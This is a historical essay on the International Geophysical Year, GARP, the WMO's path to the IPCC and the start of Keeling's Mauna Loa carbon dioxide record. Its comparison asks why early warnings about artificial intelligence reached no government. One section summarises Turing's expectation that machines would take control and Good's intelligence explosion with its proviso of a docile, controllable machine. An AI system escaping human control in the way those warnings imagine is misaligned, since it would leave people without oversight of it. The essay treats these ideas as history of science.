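# The International Geophysical Year, the Global Atmospheric Research Programme and the Route from Climate Science to Governments, Compared with Artificial Intelligence

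## Two programmes and the question about artificial intelligence

The International Geophysical Year (IGY) was a joint study of the Earth that ran from 1 July 1957 to 31 December 1958. The International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, proposed it in 1952 at the suggestion of the American physicist Lloyd Berkner, and modelled it on the International Polar Years of 1882–83 and 1932–33. At first 46 countries agreed to take part, and 67 had joined by the end, according to the National Research Council's *Forging the Future of Space Science* (2010). Participants studied the aurora, cosmic rays, glaciers, the oceans, earthquakes and the weather, among other subjects, and the first artificial satellites were launched as part of the IGY. The stated aim was to observe the physical Earth in every region on a common plan, so that researchers could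 combine the results. Each nation planned and ran its own share of the work, as Physics Today's *International Geophysical Year* (1956) explained.

The Global Atmospheric Research Programme (GARP) was narrower in subject and lasted much longer. ICSU and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, agreed on it in October 1967 after six years of negotiation, and it ran until 1982. Heymann (2025), in *Science diplomacy and politics*, calls it the largest international programme ever undertaken in the atmospheric sciences. Its main purpose was to get countries to observe the whole atmosphere together, to improve weather forecasts and study changes of climate. The International Science Council, the body into which ICSU has since merged, describes the forecasting goal more exactly as finding out how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted and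 extending daily forecasts beyond two weeks. In the summer of 1974, GARP sent about 40 ships and a dozen aircraft from 20 nations to the tropical Atlantic. In 1979, it ran a worldwide observing experiment with satellites, balloons and buoys.

Neither programme was set up to warn governments about the climate. Climate change ranked low among the IGY's priorities, according to *International Cooperation* (2026), a chapter of the American Institute of Physics' online history of global warming research. The International Science Council agrees, although it is describing its own predecessor and has every reason to claim more. IGY money paid for the start of the carbon dioxide measurements on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, but this was one project among a great many.

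GARP is harder to judge. AIP reports that its organisers had rising carbon dioxide in mind and meant to study climate as well as weather. But in the National Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Climatic Change* (1975), the American committee for GARP described the physical basis of climate as the programme's "second objective", and the committee's timetable supports that description. It appointed a panel on climatic variation only in March 1972, more than four years after the launch. In 1974, with the forecasting work well under way, it was still drawing up a plan to study climate, which is well short of issuing a warning about it.

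### Weather and climate

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at a given place and time, such as the temperature, wind, cloud and rain over Stockholm this afternoon. Climate is the average weather over a long period, by convention thirty years, together with how far and how often the weather departs from that average.

The difference matters because predicting one is not the same job as predicting the other. A forecaster starts from measurements of the air today and calculates forward. Errors in the starting picture grow as the calculation proceeds, until the forecast is worthless. That is why GARP's planners wanted observations from the tropics, the southern hemisphere and the open ocean, where they had very few. Someone estimating a future climate can leave today's weather aside and ask what average state the atmosphere will settle into under given conditions. Verner Suomi, the chairman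 of the American committee, listed several of these conditions in his foreword to the National Academy of Sciences report: the sun's output, the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, the clouds, the ice and snow, and the temperature of the upper ocean. (He was listing things that a satellite could watch, which is presumably why carbon dioxide, a gas that traps heat on its way out to space, does not appear.)

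Suomi nonetheless argued that the two jobs were closely related. The same physical processes drive weather and climate, so in his view GARP's progress on weather was already progress on climate. This view suited a committee that was asking for a new climate programme, but it is only partly right. A three-day forecast can treat the temperature of the sea as fixed, while a calculation that runs for a century has to let it change, and Suomi himself allowed that climate models would need some characteristics that forecasting models lacked. Long time scales also made it harder to find data. Instruments had recorded variations over months and decades, but for anything slower the panel had to turn to historical documents and then to geology.

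### An organisation of states and an organisation of scientists

The WMO's members are states. Its forerunner, the International Meteorological Organization, dated from the 1870s. The directors of national weather services ran it mostly by themselves and without official standing, and governments often ignored its recommendations. In 1947 diplomats in Washington negotiated a convention that made weather cooperation a matter between governments, with an official representative for each nation. The WMO took over in 1951 and soon became a United Nations agency. Most of the people who vote on programmes in its congress also run the stations and employ the observers.

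ICSU had no such control over anyone's budget. It brought together national academies and international unions, with one union for each branch of science. Each union contained associations, which contained commissions. ICSU's members could take up any question that interested them, but they had to find someone to pay for the work.

In GARP, a committee of scientists, the Joint Organizing Committee, decided what research to do, while boards of government representatives were to find the money and other support. So when these scientists later had something alarming to say about the climate, they already dealt regularly with their countries' representatives at the WMO.

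The distinction between the two kinds of body became important in the 1980s. In October 1985 scientists from 29 countries met at Villach, in Austria, and concluded that the coming decades could bring greater warming than any in human history. They attended as individuals, and their conclusions bound no government. When the WMO's congress took up their findings in May 1987, the delegates agreed that the world needed regular assessments of the science, but they wanted governments to guide the work rather than leave it to scientists acting in a personal capacity. The WMO and the United Nations Environment Programme therefore set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988.

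### From 1957 to 1988

Zillman's *A History of Climate Activities* (2009), written for the WMO, is the fullest short chronology of these events. It traces the present concern with climate to the 1950s, when better atmospheric theory, the IGY's new observations, the prospect of weather satellites, the digital computer, and a willingness to cooperate through the United Nations arrived within a few years of one another. The WMO's congress approved a climate research programme in the spring of 1979, but the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), GARP's successor, is usually dated to 1980, as in the Earth System Science Partnership's page *The World Climate Research Program (WCRP)*. GARP did not close until 1982, so the two overlapped.

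| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 1957 – December 1958 | Scientists of 67 nations carry out the IGY | Heymann |
| December 1961 | The UN General Assembly recommends that states and the WMO study the atmosphere in the light of developments in space | Heymann |
| December 1962 | The General Assembly invites ICSU to develop a research programme alongside the WMO's | Heymann |
| October 1967 | The WMO and ICSU launch GARP | Heymann |
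| 1974 | The General Assembly calls on the WMO to study climate change | Zillman |
| February 1979 | Some 350 specialists from 53 countries attend the first World Climate Conference, in Geneva | Zillman |
| 1980 | The WMO and ICSU establish the WCRP | ESSP |
| October 1985 | Scientists at Villach call for regular assessments and, if necessary, consideration of a global convention | Zillman |
| May 1987 | The WMO's congress asks for assessments under the guidance of governments | Zillman |
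| November 1988 | The IPCC holds its first session, in Geneva | Zillman |

Concern about the climate took thirty years to reach governments, even with help. The 1979 conference urged governments to foresee and prevent harmful changes that people might make to the climate. According to AIP, hardly anyone noticed. The press also ignored the Villach conference.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

In the same years a few scientists wrote about a different danger, but they were not writing to governments. Alan Turing was the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the digital computer. In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk to a discussion group in Manchester in about 1951, he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a BBC radio talk of May 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?", he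 added that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", which the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener published for his fellow scientists in *Science* in May 1960, discussed machines that learn and that act too fast for anyone to interfere. Wiener wrote that whoever starts such a machine had better be quite sure that the purpose they have put into it is the one they really want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965 in *Advances in Computers*, a series for specialists. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines, which could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far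 behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good differs from others who gave warnings because he opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine soon.

### The claim

One explanation for what happened next is that concern about climate reached governments because scientists could pass it along a network that the IGY, GARP and the WMO's weather services had already built for other purposes. On this account, warnings about machines reached no government for decades because artificial intelligence had no such network. "Reached" here means that states accepted a standing responsibility for finding out how serious the problem was, which is much less than acting on it. The IPCC is a fair marker of that step for climate.

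Climate science had a carrying network, meaning the data, models, people and official channels through which a scientific concern reaches governments. Artificial intelligence supposedly lacked one, but the network's four parts served different purposes, and artificial intelligence may have lacked some of them more completely than others.

Shared data came first. Because the IGY's participants followed a common observing plan, physicists in Moscow and Washington could argue from the same numbers, including a record of rising carbon dioxide. If the claim is right, computer scientists had no comparable series of measurements showing how fast the abilities of machines were growing. Turing's figure of a thousand years was certainly not a measurement.

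Meteorologists also shared general circulation models, which are computer programs that calculate the motion and heat of the whole atmosphere from physical laws, at points on a three-dimensional grid. They built these models to understand and predict the weather, but a laboratory can also use one to calculate how much the surface warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and a rival laboratory can repeat the experiment with its own model. Critics could dispute Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, but they had no calculation they could repeat to check it.

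Officials who cannot check a calculation have to rely on people they have dealt with before, so personal ties also mattered. In the early 1960s Harry Wexler and Victor Bugaev, the research directors of the American and Soviet weather services, together planned the World Weather Watch, the WMO's permanent system for observing the weather and exchanging the data. The Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, who chaired GARP's organising committee and later became the first chairman of the IPCC, had worked on computer forecasts in Princeton as early as 1951. In artificial intelligence such ties were few and did not last. Turing had died in 1954 and Wiener in 1964, so neither could support or dispute Good's paper when it came out.

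The official channel is the easiest part to see in the record. In 1974 the General Assembly wanted a study of climate change and could ask the WMO for one. The WMO appointed a panel of experts, which reported in 1977 that greenhouse warming remained the general scientific expectation. The WMO then convened the conference of 1979. The claim holds only if computing had no intergovernmental body that could have taken such a request.

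This account could be wrong in several ways. Concern about climate may have reached governments through other channels, such as national academies or the environmental movement, and the two programmes may have been given the credit afterwards. Even AIP, which treats the United Nations efforts as central, describes them as one part of a complicated mix of national and international initiatives. Artificial intelligence may have had more of a network than the claim implies. Or it had none, but this may have made no difference, because a minister told in 1951 of a danger expected sometime in the next thousand years would have had little reason to act.

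The data and models also helped to create the concern about climate that people and official channels then carried to governments. Without the measurements on Mauna Loa, there would have been much less to report. If computer scientists lacked comparable evidence because nobody had organised its collection, the absence of a programme explains much of the difference between the two fields. But in 1965 there may have been nothing yet to measure. In that case, a programme as large as GARP could have given Good colleagues, committees and access to the United Nations, but no evidence comparable to the rising carbon dioxide curve.

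## How the International Geophysical Year was organised and what it measured

The IGY began as a proposal for a third International Polar Year. On 5 April 1950 the American physicist James Van Allen and his wife Abigail gave a dinner at their house in Maryland for the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman, and Lloyd Berkner was among the guests. The first two Polar Years had been fifty years apart, but Berkner and Chapman did not want to wait until 1982 for the third. Chapman observed that solar activity would be near its peak in 1957–58, which decided the date. *The Genesis of the International Geophysical Year* (Korsmo, 2007) traces the proposal from the dinner through meetings in California and Pennsylvania to a joint commission of three scientific unions, and then to ICSU.

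The solar peak mattered because the proposers mostly wanted to study the upper atmosphere, where outbursts from the sun cause auroras and magnetic storms and disrupt radio. ICSU still gave this as the main subject when it sent out invitations in autumn 1952, but it also asked for other ideas and received many. By the first planning conference, in Brussels in 1953, 26 countries had joined and the programme covered nearly all the physical sciences of the Earth. Several societies had preferred a study of the whole planet to one of the poles, and Chapman suggested the new name.

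### The special committee

ICSU handed the planning to a special committee, known as CSAGI from its French name, Comité Spécial de l'Année Géophysique Internationale. Chapman was its president, Berkner its vice-president and the Belgian Marcel Nicolet its secretary-general. Its world headquarters was Nicolet's office on the outskirts of Brussels, according to James's *Data Crunching in the International Geophysical Year (1957-1958)* (2025). National committees proposed projects, an international group for each discipline combined them into a single plan, and CSAGI negotiated the rules for making observations and handling the results.

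CSAGI's members, five at first and eventually thirty, represented sciences rather than countries. Korsmo calls this a revolution in scientific governance. In many developing countries the armed forces ran geophysics, and she reports that CSAGI's example persuaded more than one of them to leave the science to scientists. "Revolution" is a strong word, and Korsmo was working for the National Science Foundation, which had financed the American programme. Members could agree on how to measure a glacier, but they could not commit a government to paying for the expedition.

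Accounts of the IGY differ on how many disciplines it included. Goossen (2020), in *A benchmark for the environment*, counts fourteen, as does James, while others count eleven. James's list suggests that the difference comes from three entries: the common observing days, which are a timetable; rockets and satellites, which are tools; and nuclear radiation, which the planners took up only in 1955. The remaining eleven are all sciences: meteorology, oceanography, glaciology, seismology (James's draft has "psychology", evidently a misprint), gravity, geomagnetism, the ionosphere, aurora and airglow, cosmic rays, solar activity, and the determination of latitude and longitude. Chapman's 1952 list had included geology and geography, but the Brussels conference dropped them as too politically controversial.

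### Who paid, and why

Most of the money for the IGY worldwide came from national governments and their armed forces, according to Goossen. The organisers hoped to persuade governments to spend about a billion extra dollars on research, by AIP's estimate. The US National Science Foundation had a total budget of $8 million in 1954, and within four years it had received $43 million for the IGY alone.

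The American armed forces had been interested in geophysics well before the dinner in Maryland. Berkner had been executive secretary of the Research and Development Board, which coordinated research for the army, navy and air force. Korsmo found that the board's panels and working groups had covered every topic in the IGY five to ten years earlier. Using submarines and missiles required accurate knowledge of the oceans, the upper air and the shape of the Earth, and much of it had to come from outside American territory. Days after the dinner, Berkner sent the State Department a report supporting free scientific exchange. In a confidential appendix, he described cooperation with foreign scientists as a source of intelligence, especially about the Soviet Union.

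Satellites gave the US government another reason to support the IGY. A satellite has to pass over other countries, but in the 1950s no law fixed how high a nation's airspace reached. Goossen explains that the Department of Defense supported a scientific satellite mainly to set a precedent for military ones. The Central Intelligence Agency liked the IGY because it offered "a clearly established peaceful motive".

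The Soviet Union took longer to decide. Under Stalin it had belonged to only two international scientific bodies, one of which was the WMO. It was invited to join the IGY in 1953, the year Stalin died, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences took eighteen months to accept. In Rome in the autumn of 1954, its delegates listened in silence while CSAGI approved an American-sponsored plan to launch satellites. A year later they presented a programme as comprehensive as the American one and offered 15 of the IGY's 48 research ships. Nikita Khrushchev agreed to a scientific satellite only after his engineers assured him that it would not divert effort from the intercontinental missile that was to launch it. After Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, he claimed that the Soviet Union had overtaken every capitalist state in science and technology.

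Other governments needed persuading too. Australia's leading radio physicist admitted he had little enthusiasm, and Argentina at first wanted no international intrusion into its affairs. But once both superpowers had joined, it began to seem that countries that stayed out would fall behind. Uruguay's scientists, for example, pointed to what Brazil and Argentina were spending. The People's Republic of China had been willing to join, but withdrew in protest when CSAGI admitted Taiwan at the last minute.

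Some people hoped that the IGY would teach the two sides to work together, and AIP concludes that it set a pattern of cooperation. Edwards (2006), in *Meteorology as Infrastructural Globalism*, describes the relationship between scientists and governments as "mutual orientation". Governments used the science to promote their idea of world order, and in exchange the scientists could promote their own. This seems fairer than saying that either group fooled the other. A general who wanted to know about high-altitude winds and a meteorologist who wanted to understand atmospheric circulation could use the same balloon station.

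The American committee had promised Congress that the IGY would end in 1958 and that the committee would not ask for more money. When the Soviet delegation proposed an extension, the Americans could not agree to call it the IGY, so for 1959 they took part in an "International Geophysical Cooperation" while the Soviet Union kept the old name.

### The weather network

The WMO expected more observations from meteorology than from any other branch of the IGY. The meteorologists' main subject was the general circulation, the pattern of winds that carries heat and moisture around the planet. Instruments on the ground record only its lowest part, so the meteorologists needed simultaneous measurements high in the air at many latitudes.

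They therefore planned three chains of stations from pole to pole. A chain along one meridian gives a vertical slice through the atmosphere at every latitude, and the US Weather Bureau later published daily slices for the line at 75°W. Edwards places the chains at 10°E, through Europe and Africa, 70–80°W, through the Americas, and 140°W, through Japan and Australia. The last must be a slip for 140°E, which passes through both countries, since 140°W runs down the eastern Pacific. The National Academies' *Meteorology Program*, the official account of the American share of the work, has 140°E. A map caption from NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, mentions a fourth line for the Soviet Union and Southeast Asia, which the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine put at 110°E in June 1957.

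The correction also affects Edwards's statement that the chains divided the globe roughly into thirds. The gap from 140°E eastward to 75°W spans 145 degrees, nearly all of it Pacific Ocean, and the fourth line did not narrow it.

Much of the American chain already existed. Canada and the United States jointly ran stations in the Canadian Arctic, the Weather Bureau had its own along the eastern United States, and a hurricane-watching network continued the line through the Caribbean to Panama. The hardest part to fill was the west coast of South America, which had no upper-air stations. The Weather Bureau arranged with the local weather services to have five there, at Guayaquil in Ecuador, Lima in Peru, and Antofagasta, Quintero and Puerto Montt in Chile. A new base at the South Pole completed the line. At the northern end, the planners had hoped to use T-3, a drifting ice island that the air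 force had occupied before. It had drifted too close to the existing stations to be worth a full programme, so they put the balloon station on the pack ice farther out.

The stations coordinated their work on agreed dates, which CSAGI called regular world days and world meteorological intervals. Meteorologists can infer little about the circulation from a wind measured over Lima on Monday if the next station south sent up its balloon on Thursday. The American planners also tried to recruit aircraft for the meteorological intervals. The airlines agreed to help as long as it did not interfere with their business, and in practice their pilots only filled in the standard forms. The Strategic Air Command was keener, and its bombers flew several missions from Puerto Rico.

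Most of the new information came from balloons. Each carried a radiosonde, a small packet of instruments with a radio transmitter. CSAGI wanted the balloons to reach 100,000 feet, or about 30 kilometres, which required bigger ones. The American panel rejected a 1,100-gram model because it was too hard to launch. An 800-gram model worked but cost too much to use everywhere, so the Weather Bureau used it for one of the two daily flights at two-thirds of its stations. Rockets went higher, in a programme that the Soviet Union had first proposed. The Americans also considered launching small rockets from balloons over Antarctica, but gave up the idea after consulting people with experience of rockets.

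Antarctica received the most attention because meteorologists knew the least about it. The United States planned three stations there and ended up with six, plus a supply base at McMurdo Sound. The observers read their surface instruments every three hours and released balloons twice a day. They radioed the results to a weather centre at Little America, on the edge of the continent, where American and visiting meteorologists drew the first weather charts of all Antarctica based on actual observations.

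The weather network had some 2,100 surface stations and 650 upper-air stations, while the networks for magnetism and the ionosphere had about 250 each. The upper-air stations, which used balloons, were spread very unevenly, and even an even spread would have left only one for every area the size of Turkey.

### From a balloon to a microcard

During the Second World War, scientists lost access to much of the data from the second Polar Year, and some of it disappeared. CSAGI therefore arranged to keep several complete copies of the IGY data in World Data Centres. The United States ran Centre A and the Soviet Union ran Centre B, each divided among several institutions, while Centre C was spread across Europe and Japan. WMO's *Fifty Years Ago* (2008) describes how the WMO set up an IGY Meteorological Data Centre at its secretariat in Geneva, which served as Centre C for weather data. Each centre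 was paid for by its host country. In principle, any researcher who could enter the country and get to the centre had a right to see the data.

A balloon released at the South Pole in 1957 shows how the system worked. As it rose, its radiosonde transmitted measurements, and the crew tracked its drift to work out the wind at each height. They radioed the results to Little America in time for the meteorologists there to use them. The full record went to the Weather Bureau's records centre in Asheville, North Carolina. Staff there brought it up to the required standard and listed it on Form 3, one of a set of tables laid out according to instructions from Geneva. They deposited the results in Centre A and sent copies to the Soviet Union and to Geneva. They also processed the records of about 100 regular American stations in this way, and submitted some 25,000 miscellaneous forms from stations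 the United States helped to run abroad.

The WMO in Geneva published the tables on microcards, which were three-by-five-inch cards carrying photographs of printed pages, shrunk so far that users needed a special reader. A full set had 16,500 cards and cost about $6,000. The same data on punched cards, which computers then used, would have taken about 10 million cards weighing around thirty tons. Edwards sees the choice of microcards as a way to let more countries afford a set, and it clearly was. But computers could not read the photographs, so anyone who had only the microcards had to have the numbers punched again before using them in a computer model.

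The set was not complete until 1961, although observations had ended in 1958, or 1959 with the extension. That was slow, but much faster than the last comparable attempt, the Réseau Mondial, which collected monthly averages from about 500 land stations. It did not publish its figures for 1911 until 1917, and some of its later volumes were thirteen years late.

By then the WMO had already decided not to continue collecting the world's weather data in Geneva. Some delegates at its 1959 congress wanted to make the collection permanent, but the majority feared that it would duplicate the work of national services and take money from them. The congress left each service to publish its own observations, and the WMO agreed to compile a catalogue of the national archives' holdings. The catalogue's IGY volume appeared in 1962, but its volume on machine-readable data did not appear until 1972.

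In meteorology, the largest part of the programme, the IGY left one very large collection of data from a short period and a rule that scientists should exchange their data freely. The permanent system, the World Weather Watch, needed a separate decision in the 1960s, which complicates the claim that the IGY left climate science a body of shared data.

### What the network missed

Politics left some holes in the record. The Soviet Union accepted other countries' measurements of radioactive fallout but did not release its own through the IGY. Australia agreed to publish, then withheld the figures for the dates of British nuclear tests on its territory in September and October 1957. At CSAGI's last meeting, in Moscow in 1958, the two superpowers agreed to disagree about which satellite data they would exchange. Weather data crossed the Iron Curtain more easily, although the Soviet weather service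 kept back the positions of some stations near its northern borders. (The US Air Weather Service worked out roughly where they were by checking which locations fitted the weather maps.)

The Pacific was a worse problem. Even at the height of the IGY, AIP notes, only one station reported upper-level winds for a stretch of the South Pacific 50 degrees of longitude wide, which would be more than 5,500 kilometres at the equator. A forecaster in New York could predict tomorrow's weather without data from there, but someone trying to calculate the circulation of the whole atmosphere could not do without it. Satellites would eventually help to solve the problem, but the weather data they returned during the IGY was of little value.

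Climate was a low priority, which affected what the organisers chose to do. According to AIP, their official reports scarcely mentioned computer modelling. The programme was also too short to study climate change. Eighteen months of observations, or thirty months with the extension, cannot establish a thirty-year average, let alone reveal a change in it. At best they can provide a baseline for later measurements.

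### Goossen's case for the IGY

Berkner presented the IGY as a starting point, calling it a "benchmark" for future scientists. Goossen adopts the word and argues that the IGY gave later environmentalists a baseline for judging how the Earth was changing. He also argues that it spread the idea of human beings as a geophysical force, able to alter the planet on the scale of natural processes. Other historians have distinguished more sharply between the geophysicists of the 1950s, who in their view took little interest in human threats to nature, and the biologists and ecologists who came after them.

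The timing supports Goossen. Chapman's 1952 list contained only natural phenomena, but the programme added satellites in 1954, radioactivity in 1955 and carbon dioxide in 1956. Geophysicists called all three "artificial", meaning that humans had added them to nature. Much like environmentalists, the Dutch scientists who proposed measuring radioactivity thought radioactive air pollution might become a serious danger to health, and they wanted to know the natural level before it rose further. More than 400 monitoring stations in 43 countries eventually sent radiation data to the IGY's centres, so the study of human effects on the atmosphere reached well beyond a few American laboratories.

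Most leading geophysicists, however, were not worried. Roger Revelle, who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, asked his colleagues to say "artificial radiation" instead of the more alarming "fall-out", and he described the burning of fossil fuels as perhaps the greatest geophysical experiment in history. The United States even carried out a geophysical experiment on purpose in 1958, when its navy exploded three small nuclear weapons above the South Atlantic to create a shell of electrons around the Earth. IGY stations and a satellite helped to measure the result. Goossen recognises this enthusiasm and argues that environmentalists adopted the geophysicists' findings but reversed their judgement, so that by the 1970s what had been called "artificial" was called "pollution".

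It is harder to show how environmentalists came by those findings. The idea that burning fuel warms the planet was older than the IGY. Guy Stewart Callendar had argued for it in the 1930s, in a paper whose title included the phrase "artificial production of carbon dioxide". Goossen cites Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which used radiation to explain the dangers of chemical pollution. But he also notes that an American bomb test had caused a worldwide outcry in 1954 by contaminating a Japanese fishing boat, so Carson's readers did not need the IGY to learn about fallout. It seems more likely that the IGY gave scientists in many countries practice in measuring carbon dioxide and fallout than that it first alerted environmentalists to them.

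The baseline is the stronger part of the argument, but only where measurements continued. The fallout record lost much of its political importance after 1963, when Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground. Most of the carbon dioxide sampling stopped after the IGY, and the Mauna Loa series became famous because it continued.

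## How the carbon dioxide record began and survived

Chemists had been measuring carbon dioxide in the air since the nineteenth century, but in the early 1950s they still could not tell whether it was increasing. Published values ran from under 200 parts per million (ppm) near the North Pole to over 350 near the equator and over the continents. (One ppm is one molecule of carbon dioxide in a million molecules of dry air.) Burning coal and oil was adding roughly 1 ppm a year, so confirming a rise from such scattered measurements might have taken decades.

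In May 1954, participants at a conference at the meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby's institute in Stockholm called for a network of stations to measure the gases that crops need. They put carbon dioxide first, partly because it might alter the climate, according to *Money for Keeling* (2024), another chapter of AIP's online history, The Discovery of Global Warming. Educational institutions paid for 15 stations across Scandinavia, where observers used a chemical solution to absorb the gas from air samples. Their readings varied from place to place and from day to day, because a nearby factory, a forest or even a flock of sheep could change them. Rossby later wrote that estimating the world's carbon dioxide in this way seemed "almost hopeless".

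Local air only partly explained the scattered Scandinavian readings. In *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2 Research* (1978), the American chemist Charles David Keeling put much of the blame on poor chemical and sampling technique. Kurt Buch, the Finn who first supervised the Scandinavian stations, had long believed that each mass of air had its own concentration, as low as 150 ppm in the high Arctic. His theory predicted scattered readings, so nobody had much reason to suspect the method. Keeling was judging his former rivals, but he had a good argument. He had taken many of his own early samples among dense vegetation, where local disturbance should have been greatest, and his daytime values varied far less than theirs.

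### Keeling's method

Keeling began this work in 1955 as a young researcher at the California Institute of Technology. Some of the money came from a foundation that car and oil companies had created to study smog in Los Angeles. He collected air in glass flasks, froze out the carbon dioxide with liquid nitrogen, and measured the pressure of the gas with a manometer, an instrument that uses a column of mercury. He had adapted its design from a 1916 paper. Because he knew the volume and temperature of the gas, he could calculate the number of molecules from its pressure.

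Keeling noticed that the carbon dioxide concentration rose at night, fell by day and settled at nearly the same value every afternoon. The Scripps CO2 Program's *The Early Keeling Curve* gives this value as about 310 ppm, while Keeling's 1978 account gives 315. At night, plants and soil release carbon dioxide into a shallow layer of still air. By afternoon, the sun's heat has mixed that layer with the air above, and a flask filled near the ground contains much the same air as one filled far away. Keeling found the same afternoon value in the rain forest of Washington State and the mountains of Arizona, and similar values on beaches and over the ocean near the equator. He concluded that the atmosphere had a background level of carbon dioxide, which the Scandinavian observers had hardly thought to look for.

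The manometer needed more than an hour for each sample, which was too slow for a worldwide survey. The infrared gas analyser, which factories used to monitor industrial processes, was faster. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, so the analyser could measure the concentration continuously and record it with a pen on a moving strip of paper. Its manufacturer did not claim that it was accurate enough for the open air, so Keeling used it only to compare outside air with tanks of reference gas, a mixture of carbon dioxide and nitrogen whose carbon dioxide concentration he had established with the manometer. His assistants switched the analyser between the two, so that it had to register only a small difference between similar gases.

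The reference gases had to stay reliable for decades, and checking them became a large part of the job. In *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (2009), Sundquist and Ralph Keeling, who took over his father's programme, describe a chain of comparisons. Staff compared each tank in use 20 to 30 times with a more permanent tank at the station, the permanent tanks at least 50 times with others in California, and some of the California tanks at least 150 times with gases measured by manometer. Even so, in the early 1970s the elder Keeling's group discovered that the analysers responded differently to carbon dioxide in nitrogen and carbon dioxide in air. They had to raise every value in the record by 2.5 to 4 ppm, equivalent to several years of growth. The corrected record still showed the rise, because an error that affects all the readings in much the same way largely cancels out when one is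 subtracted from another.

The remaining problem was contamination. At Little America in Antarctica, fuel burned at the base made the otherwise steady line on the chart jump. On Mauna Loa, about half the records showed some disturbance from volcanic vents, fires and engines on the island, or air that had blown up the slope after plants had removed some of its carbon dioxide. Keeling kept only the data from periods when the wind blew downhill or strongly from the side and the concentration stayed nearly constant for several hours. At the South Pole, staff filled flasks by hand, and whoever took the sample had to breathe out, breathe in slightly, and walk ten steps into the wind without exhaling.

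The flask samples from aircraft and the South Pole also formed regular series, although Keeling did not apply the Mauna Loa rule to them. This suggests that the regularity at Mauna Loa was not just a result of discarding the readings that varied. Sundquist and Keeling add that later analysis traced the rejected variations on Mauna Loa to vegetation, car exhaust and the volcano.

### Wexler, Revelle and the IGY money

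Early in 1956 Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau invited Keeling to Washington for an interview, which lasted fifteen minutes. The Weather Bureau had a wooden hut near the summit of Mauna Loa and, at Wexler's urging, was planning an observatory where people could live. Keeling proposed to put an infrared analyser there, in air that had crossed thousands of miles of ocean. They also discussed a second one for Antarctica. Wexler asked mainly about costs, and by the end he had decided to seek the money from the American share of the IGY.

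Roger Revelle, at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, was making his own plans. That spring, he and the chemist Hans Suess told an IGY planning meeting that scientists should measure carbon dioxide in the sea and the air together. Their immediate aim was to learn how seawater takes up the gas, but their ultimate goal was to understand what fifty years of industrial emissions would do to the climate. This part of the IGY was therefore concerned with the climate from the start. With Wexler's agreement, Revelle found funds for a laboratory at Scripps and hired Keeling to run it.

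Most of the IGY planners who heard about the analysers thought them a waste, because the published data seemed to prove that carbon dioxide varied too much for cheap chemical methods ever to be inadequate. Wexler had been impressed by five days of nearly constant readings that Keeling had taken at 3,500 metres in California's White Mountains, and he backed the expensive method on that slight evidence. The Weather Bureau bought four analysers with its IGY funds.

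Revelle wanted a survey of carbon dioxide over the whole globe, from ships and aircraft, that could be repeated in ten or twenty years to see whether the level had changed. Wexler wanted a continuous record on Mauna Loa. When the equipment for the volcano was ready, Revelle insisted that the survey came first and did not sign Keeling's travel orders. With the IGY nearing its end, Wexler sent the meteorologist Ben Harlin instead, who installed the analyser in March 1958 with the help of the observatory's director, Jack Pales. On its first day it measured 313 ppm, within 1 ppm of what Keeling had told Harlin to expect.

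Keeling later called this agreement an accident. The concentration rose in April and again in May, then power failures stopped the analyser for several weeks. In July the concentration was below the March value, and in late August it fell again. He worried that the record would be as erratic as the Scandinavian ones. He began to recognise a yearly cycle only when the concentration began to climb steadily after November.

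### The 1960 paper

*The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere* (Keeling, 1960) reported the results in four pages. Continuous analysers had run at Little America, on Mauna Loa and at La Jolla, California, where Scripps is. Others had collected air in flasks at the South Pole, on drifting Arctic ice, on a Pacific cruise, and from Air Force planes flying at 5 to 6 kilometres. Keeling's monthly table ran from September 1957 to March 1960, with many gaps. The Mauna Loa series covered about two years.

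Most of the paper was about seasonal changes in carbon dioxide. Throughout the northern hemisphere, the concentration peaked in spring and reached its minimum around the end of the growing season. The difference was about 5 ppm on Mauna Loa and larger farther north. The obvious explanation was that plants take up the gas in summer and release it as they breathe and decay. Keeling tested this by measuring carbon isotopes. Plants take up carbon-12 more readily than the heavier carbon-13, so carbon that has been through a plant has a recognisable ratio of the two. In samples from the Pacific coast, the carbon that came and went with the seasons had the ratio found in land plants. Antarctica had no visible cycle, presumably because the southern continents have much less vegetation at those latitudes. Keeling called these conclusions tentative because he had few isotope measurements.

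The long-term rise took up a single paragraph of the paper. Wherever the data covered more than a year, the average was higher in the second year than in the first. Over the northern Pacific, the concentration rose by between 0.5 and 1.2 ppm a year. At the South Pole, which had the longest record and no seasonal cycle to obscure the trend, it rose by about 1.3 ppm a year.

Revelle and Suess's figures implied a rise of 1.4 ppm a year if all the carbon dioxide from burning fuel stayed in the air. This was close to the measured rise, which suggested that the oceans were absorbing almost nothing, the opposite of what Revelle and Suess had predicted in 1957. Guy Stewart Callendar had reached a similar conclusion in 1958, partly from the Scandinavian data. Keeling was more careful. He pointed out that the seasonal swing in the north was several times larger than the annual increase, so a slight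 change in whatever caused the swing could have hidden the ocean's effect.

### How much stays in the air

A short calculation shows that he was right to hesitate. The atmosphere weighs about 5.1 million billion tonnes, and a millionth of that is 5.1 billion tonnes. But ppm is a count of molecules, and the carbon atom in a molecule of carbon dioxide weighs 12 units while an average molecule of air weighs 29. So 1 ppm of carbon dioxide contains 5.1 × 12/29, or about 2.1 billion tonnes of carbon.

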